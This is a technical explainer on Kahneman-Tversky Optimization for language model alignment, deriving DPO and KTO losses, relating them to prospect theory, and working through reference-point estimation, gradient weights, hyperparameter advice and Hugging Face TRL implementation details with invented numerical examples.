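# Reference-point rewards in language model alignment: Kahneman-Tversky Optimization and its relation to pairwise preference learning

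## What does it mean to score an answer against a reference point?

Reference-point rewards are a way of training language models on human feedback. Training gives each answer a score, subtracts a number called the reference point, and treats a positive result as a gain and a negative result as a loss. The best-known method of this kind is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), from Stanford University and the company Contextual AI. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it to train models on answers individually labelled good or bad. Most rival methods, including the usual baseline, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), need a judgement between two answers to the same prompt.

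KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses. KTO takes its reward from DPO and the idea of a reference point from prospect theory.

### Rewards and the reference model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer $y$ gives the probability of the whole answer to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. These products are tiny, so researchers work with their natural logarithms, measured in nats. An answer of a few dozen tokens can easily have a log-probability of −42 nats. In reinforcement learning, a system that chooses actions is called a policy. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and its actions are answers.

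A model that has only been pretrained on web text continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly produced George W. Bush, then continued with text about internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects much of this by training the model to imitate example answers, which means minimising $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ for each prompt $x$ and example answer $y$.

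Imitation cannot use the judgement that an answer is bad, or that one acceptable answer is better than another. People often find it easier to make such judgements than to write good answers themselves, and preference training makes use of them. In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert places preference training second among the three main methods of post-training, after SFT and alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Preference training mostly shapes style and the subtler things people like in an answer, with a smaller gain in ability.

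The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI hired 40 contractors and began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they used a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to adjust the language model so that its answers earned higher rewards. The contractors preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

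That last stage has a built-in danger. The reward model is only accurate for answers like those it saw in training, and a policy that chases reward without restraint will drift to odd text that happens to score well. RLHF therefore keeps a frozen copy of the model from the end of SFT, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charges the policy for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

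The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second is the penalty, and the setting $\beta$ fixes its price. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence equals zero when the two distributions match and is positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy has moved to 0.9 and 0.1. RLHF averages over the policy's probabilities, so the divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. Averaging over the reference model's probabilities instead would give about 0.51 nats.

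### From a comparison to the DPO loss

Training a reward model on comparisons requires some assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

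The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here it turns the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that the higher-reward answer is preferred. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one unit gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Because only the difference matters, rewards of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as rewards of 103 and 102, so we can't tell from comparisons alone whether both answers were good or both were terrible.

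RLHF with a separate reward model works, but it takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, because it involves several networks and constant sampling from the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a little algebra removes the need for both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

The derivation starts from the penalised objective above and asks which policy maximises it for a given reward. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising the policy's average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. The reward can then go inside the logarithm. Define a new distribution

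$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

and the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy: the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied up or down according to its reward, then rescaled so that everything sums to one.

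In the two-answer example, if the rewards are 1 and 0 and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy assigns the answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If $\beta$ is 0.5, staying near the reference model matters less, and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12.

For real language models nobody can compute $Z(x)$. It is a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{250}$ answers of fifty tokens each. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

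$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which measures how much more probable an answer is under the policy than under the reference model. The second term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is unknown, but it is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so this term cancels.

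What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can supply. Put the policy in training in the place of $\pi^*$, and write $\hat r_w$ for the implicit reward of the preferred answer and $\hat r_l$ for that of the rejected one. Each is $\beta$ times the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. Ask for the observed human choices to be as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

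$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l\big)$$

The loss has no separate KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint enters through the reference model's probabilities instead.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the loss works. A user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. A labeller prefers an answer that recommends cold water over one that recommends a hot iron.

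| | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference model | Difference (nats) | Times β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold water (preferred) | −42 | −45 | +3 | +0.3 |
| Hot iron (rejected) | −51 | −50 | −1 | −0.1 |

The implicit rewards differ by 0.4. Since σ(0.4) is 0.599, the loss is −log(0.599), or 0.51. When training began, the policy and the reference model were identical, so both implicit rewards were zero and the loss was log 2, or 0.69. The policy has therefore made some progress on this pair. The gradient from this pair is scaled by σ(−0.4), which is about 0.40. This factor started at 0.5 and would fall to 0.02 if the difference grew to 4, so a pair gradually stops affecting the policy as the policy comes to order it correctly by a wide margin.

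Beta controls how soon that happens. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. At 0.5, the same log-probabilities would give a scaled gap of 2 and a loss of only 0.13. On the summarisation task, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. The models had at most six billion parameters, which is small by later standards, but DPO was so much simpler to run than PPO that a narrow win was enough to recommend it.

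The derivation equates the implicit reward with the true reward only at the optimum and only if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and even then only up to the missing term $\beta \log Z(x)$. In the two-answer example, where $\beta$ is 1, the true rewards were 1 and 0. The best policy's implicit rewards are log(0.73/0.5) and log(0.27/0.5), or 0.38 and −0.62. The gap between them is still 1, but both are lower than the true rewards by 0.62, which is log Z. This shift doesn't affect a method that compares the two answers, but a method that scores a single answer needs a reference point to determine whether 0.38 is high.

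### Gains and losses in prospect theory

Psychologists had met a similar problem decades earlier. Standard economic theory held that people judge a risky choice by the total wealth it might leave them with. In an example from Kahneman and Tversky (1984), a person with wealth W who is offered a 20-dollar bet on a coin toss would compare W with an even chance of W + 20 or W − 20. Kahneman and Tversky thought this psychologically unrealistic, because people facing a small bet think about winning or losing 20 dollars and hardly about their total wealth.

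Kahneman and Tversky (1979) had already built a theory on this observation in *Prospect Theory*. It assigns value to gains and losses from a reference point, which is often the status quo. Its value function is a curve that turns each gain or loss into felt value. Each further dollar matters less the farther the outcome already is from the reference point, which is called diminishing sensitivity. The curve therefore flattens in both directions, forming a stretched S that is concave for gains and convex for losses. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is called loss aversion. The theory also has a rule for how people weigh probabilities, which KTO leaves out.

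Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on the curve. They recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions at a computer. On a typical trial the screen showed a gamble, such as a 25% chance of 150 dollars and a 75% chance of 50, next to a list of seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount in turn. A second, finer list narrowed down the sum that the student considered as good as the gamble. From these choices Tversky and Kahneman fitted a curve for each student. Call the outcome $z$ and the reference point $z_0$, as Ethayarajh and colleagues later did, and let $d = |z - z_0|$ be the distance between them. The curve is then

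$$v(z) = d^{\,\alpha} \ \text{ for a gain}, \qquad v(z) = -\lambda\, d^{\,\alpha} \ \text{ for a loss}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast sensitivity diminishes, and $\lambda$ is the extra weight on losses. The median estimates were $\alpha$ = 0.88 and $\lambda$ = 2.25.

With the reference point at zero, a gain of 100 dollars has a value of 100^0.88, or 57.5. A loss of 100 dollars has a value of −2.25 × 57.5, or −129.5. Doubling the gain to 200 dollars raises its value to 105.9, so the second 100 dollars adds about 48, compared with 57.5 for the first. This diminishing sensitivity is mild, and loss aversion has a much larger effect at these stakes.

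Moving the reference point has a larger effect than either of these. If the reference point is the expected bonus, an employee who expected 150 dollars and receives 100 has a loss of 50, with a value of −70.4. For a colleague who expected nothing, the same 100 dollars is a gain with a value of +57.5.

These parameters are medians from a small group of students whose pay did not depend on their choices, and the fit is loose in places. When the students were asked how large a prize would make up for an even chance of losing 100 dollars, their median answer was 202 dollars. The median curve predicts about 251 dollars if both chances are weighted equally. The data are only precise enough to say that losses count roughly double.

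The evidence for the reference point itself is more striking. In one problem, the students compared two gambles. The first offered an even chance of losing 20 dollars or winning 50, and the second an even chance of losing 50 dollars or winning a prize. They said how large the prize had to be to make the gambles equally attractive. The median answer was 112 dollars, so they required 62 dollars more in possible winnings to offset 30 dollars more in possible losses. Tversky and Kahneman then added 70 dollars to the three fixed amounts, which turned every loss into a gain. If this had made no difference, the required prize would also have risen by 70 dollars, to 182. The median answer was 149, so the students now required only 29 dollars more in the larger gain to offset a reduction of 30 dollars in the smaller one.

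### Pairwise and pointwise objectives

Adding the same amount to both options changed what the students chose, but in the Bradley-Terry model the addition cancels out. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) uses the same distinction to sort loss functions for language models. A pairwise objective, such as DPO, depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. A pointwise objective raises the rewards of good answers and lowers those of bad ones separately, whatever the gap between them.

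For the wine-stain prompt, the implicit rewards were 0.3 for cold water and −0.1 for the hot iron. Suppose further training lowers both by 1 because the policy has shifted probability to other answers. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the log-probability of each answer falls by 10 nats, or 0.2 nats per token if the answers are fifty tokens long. The gap between the rewards is still 0.4, so the DPO loss is still 0.51.

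The simplest pointwise objective is the loss used to train ordinary yes-or-no classifiers. This loss is $-\log \sigma(r - z_0)$ for a good answer and $-\log \sigma(z_0 - r)$ for a bad one. KTO's loss curve has a different shape, but it uses the difference $r - z_0$ in the same way.

| Total loss for the two answers | Rewards 0.3 and −0.1 | Rewards −0.7 and −1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise (DPO) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
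| Pointwise, reference point 0 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| Pointwise, reference point −1 | 1.48 | 1.20 |

With the reference point at zero, the fall turns the good answer from a gain into a loss. The upward push on it grows by more than half, while the downward push on the hot iron answer roughly halves. If the reference point also falls by 1, the training loss returns to 1.20 and the pushes return to their earlier sizes. A pairwise objective makes this correction automatically, because the partner answer's reward has shifted by the same amount. A pointwise objective relies on the reference point for the correction, so its accuracy depends on the value chosen for that point.

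In exchange, the pointwise loss can use the cold-water answer even if nobody wrote the hot-iron one. It does not require unpaired data, though, because "pointwise" describes the loss and not the dataset. A developer can always split a pair into one answer marked good and one marked bad, and Gorbatovski and colleagues ran all their pointwise losses on ordinary preference pairs.

The terms "reference model" and "reference point" are often confused in this literature. The reference model is a language model that supplies the probability in the denominator of the implicit reward. The reference point is a single number, in the same units as the reward, and is used only after the reward has been computed. In the wine-stain example, the reference model gave cold water a log-probability of −45, which made the unscaled reward +3 nats. That reward is a gain of 2 nats if the reference point is 1 nat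 and a loss of 2 nats if the reference point is 5 nats, even though the reference model is the same in both cases.

A loss can also have only a reference model or only a reference point. DPO has a reference model but subtracts no separate reference point, although Ethayarajh and colleagues interpret the rejected answer as one. Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning, one of the pointwise losses in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison, has no reference model. It scores an answer by the log-odds that the policy produces it, and pushes that score up or down from a fixed reference point of zero.

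## How does Kahneman-Tversky Optimization compute its loss?

In the wine-stain example, the reference point was a number picked by hand. KTO estimates its reference point afresh at every training step, and it replaces the classifier's loss curve with one modelled on the value function of prospect theory. Its reward $r$ is the implicit reward without the factor β, which leaves the plain log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, in nats. With $z_0$ as the reference point, the loss for a single answer is

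$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \lambda_y - v(x,y), \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda_y$ stands for $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, whichever matches the answer's label. The $\lambda_y$ at the front of the formula only keeps the loss from going negative, and removing it would not affect training. If both weights equal 1, every loss lies between 0 and 1, and an answer whose reward equals the reference point has a loss of 0.5 under either label. The loss approaches 0 as a desirable answer's reward rises far above the reference point, or as an undesirable answer's reward falls far below it.

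### Why the curve is logistic

Tversky and Kahneman's curve raises the distance from the reference point to the power 0.88. Ethayarajh and colleagues dropped this power function because the exponent makes training numerically unstable. At a distance $d$, the curve's slope is $0.88\,d^{-0.12}$, which is 0.88 at one nat, 4.6 at a millionth of a nat, and infinite at zero. Every reward and the reference point are 0 when training begins, so the slope would be infinite at the first update.

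The logistic function keeps the stretched S shape and has a finite slope everywhere, but unlike the power function, it levels off far from the reference point. With β at 0.1, its slope at 100 nats is about 0.000005, while the power function's slope there is still 0.51, more than half its slope at one nat. The logistic curve is also equally steep at equal distances on either side of the reference point, so it contains no loss aversion. Any extra weight on losses has to come from $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$.

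The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correspond only loosely to the λ of prospect theory. That λ multiplies every outcome below the reference point, whereas $\lambda_U$ multiplies every answer labelled undesirable, whatever its reward. The two schemes agree only once training has moved all the undesirable answers below the reference point and all the desirable ones above it. Until then, a desirable answer with a reward below $z_0$ is a loss in prospect theory's sense but still carries the weight $\lambda_D$. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a larger $\lambda_D$ for such answers might work better, but leave this to future work. Both weights are 1 by default.

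β sets how quickly the value curve flattens. At ten nats above the reference point, the value of a desirable answer is 0.52 if β is 0.01, 0.73 if β is 0.1, and 0.99 if β is 0.5. In prospect theory's terms, a larger β means more risk aversion among gains and more risk seeking among losses, since the curve bends more sharply on both sides. In DPO, β comes from the coefficient on the KL penalty and forms part of the reward. The KTO paper instead adds β to the value function by hand, without such a derivation. It reports that β has a similar practical effect in both methods, controlling how far the policy drifts from the reference model.

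### One training step

The remaining term is the reference point, $z_0$. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer against all the answers the model could have given to the same prompt. The natural choice for $z_0$ is then the average reward of the policy's own answers, which is by definition the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. In the two-answer example, where the policy had moved from even chances to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence was 0.37 nats. The likelier answer has a reward of 0.59, which is a gain of 0.22 relative to $z_0$. The other has a reward of −1.61, which is a loss of 1.98.

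Computing this average properly would mean sampling many answers from the policy for every prompt at every step. Sampling is slow because a model must write its answers token by token, whereas it can score an existing answer in a single pass. KTO therefore borrows answers that are already at hand. It works within a microbatch, the group of examples that one processor handles at once, and pairs each prompt with the answer that belongs to the next prompt. The last prompt gets the first answer. The estimate is

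$$\hat z_0 = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1$$

where $m$ is the number of examples in the microbatch. All of them share this one number.

Take an invented microbatch of four, partway through training.

| Prompt | Its own answer | Label | Reward of own answer | Borrowed answer | Log-ratio of borrowed answer |
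|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get red wine out of cotton | Rinse in cold water | Desirable | +12 | Sydney | +3 |
| Name the capital of Australia | Sydney | Undesirable | −6 | A birthday rhyme | +6 |
| Write a birthday rhyme | A birthday rhyme | Desirable | +5 | Forty minutes | +2 |
| How long to boil an egg | Forty minutes | Undesirable | −2 | Rinse in cold water | +5 |

"Sydney" is an irrelevant reply to a question about wine stains, and both models give it a tiny probability. KTO uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, and here the policy's log-probability is 3 nats higher than the reference model's. The four log-ratios in the last column average 4, so $z_0$ is 4.

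This example uses β = 0.1 and sets both weights to 1. The cold-water answer is 8 nats above the reference point, or 0.8 after scaling by β. Since σ(0.8) = 0.690, its loss is 1 − 0.690 = 0.310. "Sydney" is 10 nats below the reference point, which gives σ(1) = 0.731 and a loss of 0.269. The rhyme, one nat above the reference point, has a loss of 0.475, and the egg answer has a loss of 0.354. The average loss over the microbatch is 0.352.

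The optimiser then adjusts the policy to reduce this average, treating $z_0$ as a constant. Otherwise, it could also reduce the loss on the cold-water answer by making the borrowed answers in the mismatched pairs less probable, which would lower $z_0$ and widen the gap. For undesirable answers, it could reduce the loss by raising $z_0$. Ethayarajh and colleagues hold $z_0$ constant for stability, so the mismatched pairs affect how strongly the policy learns from the real ones but are never training examples themselves.

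KTO pairs answers with other prompts because this gives a less extreme estimate of how far the policy has moved in general, though it requires an extra pass through the models. Averaging the rewards in the fourth column would avoid that pass, since KTO has to compute them anyway. But somebody chose those answers because they were good or bad, and training directly changes their probabilities, so their rewards tend to be unusually large in one direction or the other. A teaching example in ContextualAI's *Human-Aware Loss Functions (HALOs)*, a code library for KTO and related losses, does use matched answers. It measures each desirable answer against the undesirable ones in the batch, and vice versa, so unlike the full method, it needs both labels in every batch.

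### What the estimate gets wrong

A true KL divergence can't be negative, but an average of a few log-ratios can, so KTO clamps the estimate at zero. In the two-answer example, suppose KTO estimated the divergence from one answer sampled from the policy. The estimate would be 0.59 nine times in ten and −1.61 one time in ten, giving a correct average of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.66. Clamping the −1.61 to 0 raises the average to 0.53, which is too high, but reduces the standard deviation to 0.18. KTO likewise accepts an upward bias in return for less noise.

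Borrowing answers introduces its own errors, which can make the estimate too high or too low. The log-ratios no longer come from answers that the policy would give to the prompt. Training may also make an undesirable answer less probable after any prompt, including the one it has been moved to, which makes the estimate too low. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge these errors, but argue that a biased reference point is realistic because people overweight whatever they have judged recently. The analogy gives no reason to expect this particular bias to resemble the human one.

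The clamp also means that the reference point fully offsets a uniform rise in the log-ratios but may offset only part of a uniform fall. If every log-ratio in the table rises by 10 nats, the reference point rises from 4 to 14, the distances stay at 8 and 10 nats, and the losses on the cold-water answer and "Sydney" do not change. If every log-ratio falls by 10 nats instead, the borrowed answers have log-ratios of −7, −4, −8 and −5. These average −6, so KTO sets $z_0$ to 0. The cold-water answer, with a reward of 2, is then only 2 nats above the reference point, and "Sydney", at −16, is 16 nats below it.

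| | Cold water (desirable) | Sydney (undesirable) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if $z_0$ could be −6 | 0.310 | 0.269 |
| Loss with $z_0$ clamped at 0 | 0.450 | 0.168 |

So a general rise in the rewards cancels out, as it would in DPO, but a general fall does not. "Sydney" gets a low loss for becoming less probable even though the policy has lowered the rewards of the other responses by the same amount.

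### How hard each answer pushes

The loss does not show how much an answer changes the policy. That depends on the gradient, the direction and size of the adjustment that would reduce the loss fastest. Write $s$ for the logistic term in the loss: 0.690 for cold water and 0.731 for "Sydney" in the original microbatch. The slope of the logistic function is $s(1-s)$. The reference model is frozen and $z_0$ counts as a constant, so the only part of the reward that training can change is $\log \pi(y \mid x)$. By the chain rule, the gradient for one answer is

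$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mp\, \lambda_y\, \beta\, s(1-s)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

with a minus sign for a desirable answer and a plus sign for an undesirable one. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second. SFT has the gradient $-\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$. On a desirable answer, then, KTO moves the policy in the same direction as SFT would, with a variable weight in front. On an undesirable answer it moves in exactly the opposite direction.

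For cold water the weight is 0.1 × 0.690 × 0.310, or 0.0214. For "Sydney" it is 0.1 × 0.731 × 0.269, or 0.0197. If the reference point were 0 and the rewards stayed as they are, both weights would change:

| | Loss, $z_0$ = 4 | Weight, $z_0$ = 4 | Loss, $z_0$ = 0 | Weight, $z_0$ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold water (desirable, reward 12) | 0.310 | 0.0214 | 0.231 | 0.0178 |
| Sydney (undesirable, reward −6) | 0.269 | 0.0197 | 0.354 | 0.0229 |

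The weight is largest at the reference point and shrinks with distance on both sides. Lowering $z_0$ moves it away from the cold-water answer, which loses weight, and closer to "Sydney", which gains weight. The desirable answer's share of the total push drops from 52% to 44%. A developer would have to raise $\lambda_D$ by 40% to restore the earlier balance. The effect reverses for answers on the wrong side of the reference point. For example, a desirable answer with a reward of −6 would gain weight if $z_0$ fell from 4 to 0.

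Ethayarajh and colleagues explain the reference point by arguing that if the model bluntly raises the reward of a desirable answer, the KL term rises too and no progress is made, which forces the model to learn exactly what makes an answer good. The gradient formula supports a weaker claim. With $z_0$ held constant, the update does not penalize divergence. After a blunt rise, the distances between the rewards and $z_0$ are unchanged, and so are the gradient weights. Training therefore keeps pushing good answers up and bad answers down until the policy has separated them.

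### Why extreme answers drop out

The factor $s(1-s)$ is at most a quarter, and it approaches zero as $s$ approaches 0 or 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues state in Proposition 4.1 that KTO's update from an answer therefore tends to zero as the answer's reward tends to plus or minus infinity. With DPO and the classifier loss, the update also shrinks toward zero for answers that the policy has comfortably right, but only with KTO does it do so for answers that the policy has badly wrong.

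This table compares the weights for a desirable answer with β at 0.1. The classifier loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$, has the weight $\beta(1-s)$.

| Reward minus reference point (nats) | KTO weight | Classifier-loss weight |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.000005 | 0.100 |
| −50 | 0.0007 | 0.099 |
| −20 | 0.0105 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.0250 | 0.050 |
| +20 | 0.0105 | 0.012 |
| +50 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

When an example is 50 nats on the wrong side of the reference point, the classifier loss has a gradient close to its maximum, while KTO's gradient is under 3% of its maximum.

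KTO largely ignores an answer labelled good if the policy has learned from thousands of other examples that such an answer is terrible. The label may well be wrong, since users click the wrong button and raters misread questions, and in that case ignoring it protects the policy from noise. But the answer may also be good in a way that the policy has not yet learned to recognize. Ignoring it can then lead to underfitting, meaning that the policy fails to learn distinctions that are in the data. *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* recommends a lower β and more passes through the data to counter this. For an answer 50 nats on the wrong side of the reference point, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the weight from under 3% of its maximum to 94%.

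The protection against bad labels is also weaker early in training. Every reward is 0 at the first step, so every answer, including any mislabelled one, has the maximum weight. A mislabelled answer loses its influence only if training on the other answers moves its reward far in the direction opposite to its label, faster than its own updates move it back. This is plausible if mistakes are rare and scattered, but less so if raters keep making the same mistake.

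Length also matters because the reward sums the log-ratios of all the tokens in an answer. A change of 0.1 nats per token changes the reward by 5 nats for a 50-token answer and by 50 nats for a 500-token answer. With the reference point at 0 and β at 0.1, the short answer would have a weight of 0.0235 and the long one 0.0007. Long answers reach the flat parts of the curve much sooner, and they also tend to dominate the average when they are used to estimate $z_0$.

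### Recommended settings

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that results depend more on the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, than on any other setting. The best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO. They suggest starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ with the common optimiser AdamW, compared with DPO's default of 5 × 10⁻⁷. They argue that KTO needs larger steps because the reward minus the reference point tends to be much smaller in KTO. KTO's first update does weight each answer by only β/4, half of DPO's β/2. But AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a uniform difference, so the need for a tenfold rate probably has other causes as well. Their main comparisons with DPO used DPO's default rate for every method, which if anything put KTO at a disadvantage.

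For β they recommend 0.01 to 0.10 for larger models that have already gone through SFT, and 0.10 to 1.00 for smaller models that go straight to KTO. Their best settings on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, follow this pattern. For Llama-3 8B, from Meta, β was 0.05 after SFT and 0.10 without it. For the smaller Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, from Alibaba, it was 0.10 and 0.50. The gradient formula shows how much these choices change the range over which an answer counts:

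| β | Largest possible weight | Distance at which the weight has halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 176 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 17.6 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 3.5 nats |

With β at 0.5, an answer loses half its weight once its probability changes by a factor of about 34. With β at 0.01, hardly any answer reaches the flat part of the curve, so KTO gives nearly all of them similar weight.

The microbatch must contain at least two examples, because with only one, the prompt would be paired with its own answer and $z_0$ would equal the reward whenever the reward was positive. A desirable answer would then keep a loss of 0.5 and the maximum weight, however probable it became. Larger microbatches make the estimate less noisy. If the borrowed log-ratios had a standard deviation of 8 nats, their average would have a standard deviation of 5.7 nats with two examples and 2 nats with sixteen. The 5.7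 nats is more than the shift that changed the balance between cold water and "Sydney" by 40%. The original KTO experiments used an effective batch, the total number of examples behind each update, of 32, and the recommended range is 8 to 128.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ mainly serve to correct for unequal numbers of good and bad answers. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, the rule is

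$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2}$$

If there are ten undesirable answers for every desirable one, a developer would leave $\lambda_U$ at 1 and set $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15, a range found by trial and error. The desirable answers as a group then get 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones, whereas loss aversion would give the undesirable ones more. On a mix of three datasets of human preferences, Ethayarajh and colleagues got the best results when this ratio was 4 to 3, whichever label was in the minority. On UltraFeedback, the best ratio was 1 to 1. The researchers suspect that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and they expect that a ratio below 1 may work better for a task such as preventing toxic output.

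### What the TRL library implements

Many developers will encounter KTO through TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library. The *TRL v1.0* announcement listed SFT, DPO and three other kinds of trainer as stable, but not KTO. By August 2026 developers could import KTO from the main package and run it with a single command given on TRL's download page. The documentation's example trains a half-billion-parameter model on about 14,000 examples in roughly half an hour on eight H100 processors.

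Hugging Face's current documentation, *KTO Trainer*, gives the loss as $w(y)\,(1 - v)$, with the weight for the label outside the value function. This expands to $\lambda_y - \lambda_y s$, the same as the original loss. By default, β is 0.1 and both weights are 1. The documentation describes KTO as weighting the two kinds of answer asymmetrically to reflect human loss aversion, but the default weights are equal.

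The practical advice differs more than the mathematics:

| Setting | Original recommendation | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Start at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Default 1 × 10⁻⁶; stay between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Examples per step | At least 2 | At least 4 |
| Effective batch | 8 to 128 | 16 to 128 |
| $\lambda_D n_D / \lambda_U n_U$ | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.33 |

Hugging Face advises against a learning rate above 1 × 10⁻⁶ for most models when β is 0.1, and recommends lowering the rate further for smaller β. The KTO paper's best setting for Llama-3 8B after SFT combined a β of 0.05 with a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, at least five times what this advice allows. Neither source reports an experiment that would settle the disagreement, so developers have to try several rates.

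TRL also computes the reference point slightly differently. In the 2025 source code, Hugging Face pairs each prompt with the previous answer instead of the next one, which makes no difference in principle. The code then averages the log-ratios over all the processors before clamping the result at zero. If the borrowed answers average +6 on one processor and −2 on another, the published formula, applied to each microbatch, would give reference points of 6 and 0, while TRL's code gives both processors a reference point of 2. More processors therefore make the estimate steadier. Gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several small batches before each update, doesn't make it steadier because every small batch gets its own estimate.

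The library prepares the mismatched pairs before training starts, so it has to go through the data in a fixed order, and each prompt has the same mismatched answer on every pass. If several answers to one prompt are adjacent in the dataset, the "mismatched" answer can be a real answer to that prompt, which the method is meant to avoid.

Developers can follow the estimate during training because TRL logs it as "kl". TRL multiplies the rewards by β before logging them, but does not scale "kl". With β at 0.1, the cold-water answer would appear with a reward of 1.2 beside a "kl" of 4. Dividing the reward by β gives 12 nats, so the answer is a gain of 8 nats, even though the logged values make it look like a loss.

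TRL also offers a loss called "apo_zero_unpaired". In the 2025 code, it uses KTO's formulas with $z_0$ fixed at 0 instead of estimated, so the weights for cold water and "Sydney" would be 0.0178 and 0.0229. Hugging Face recommends it when the desirable answers are better than the model's default answers.

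## What does the reference point change, and what happens when its estimate falls to zero?

KTO estimates $z_0$, while TRL's "apo_zero_unpaired" loss fixes it at 0. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that, with the estimate, a crude increase in rewards also raises $z_0$ and so brings no benefit.

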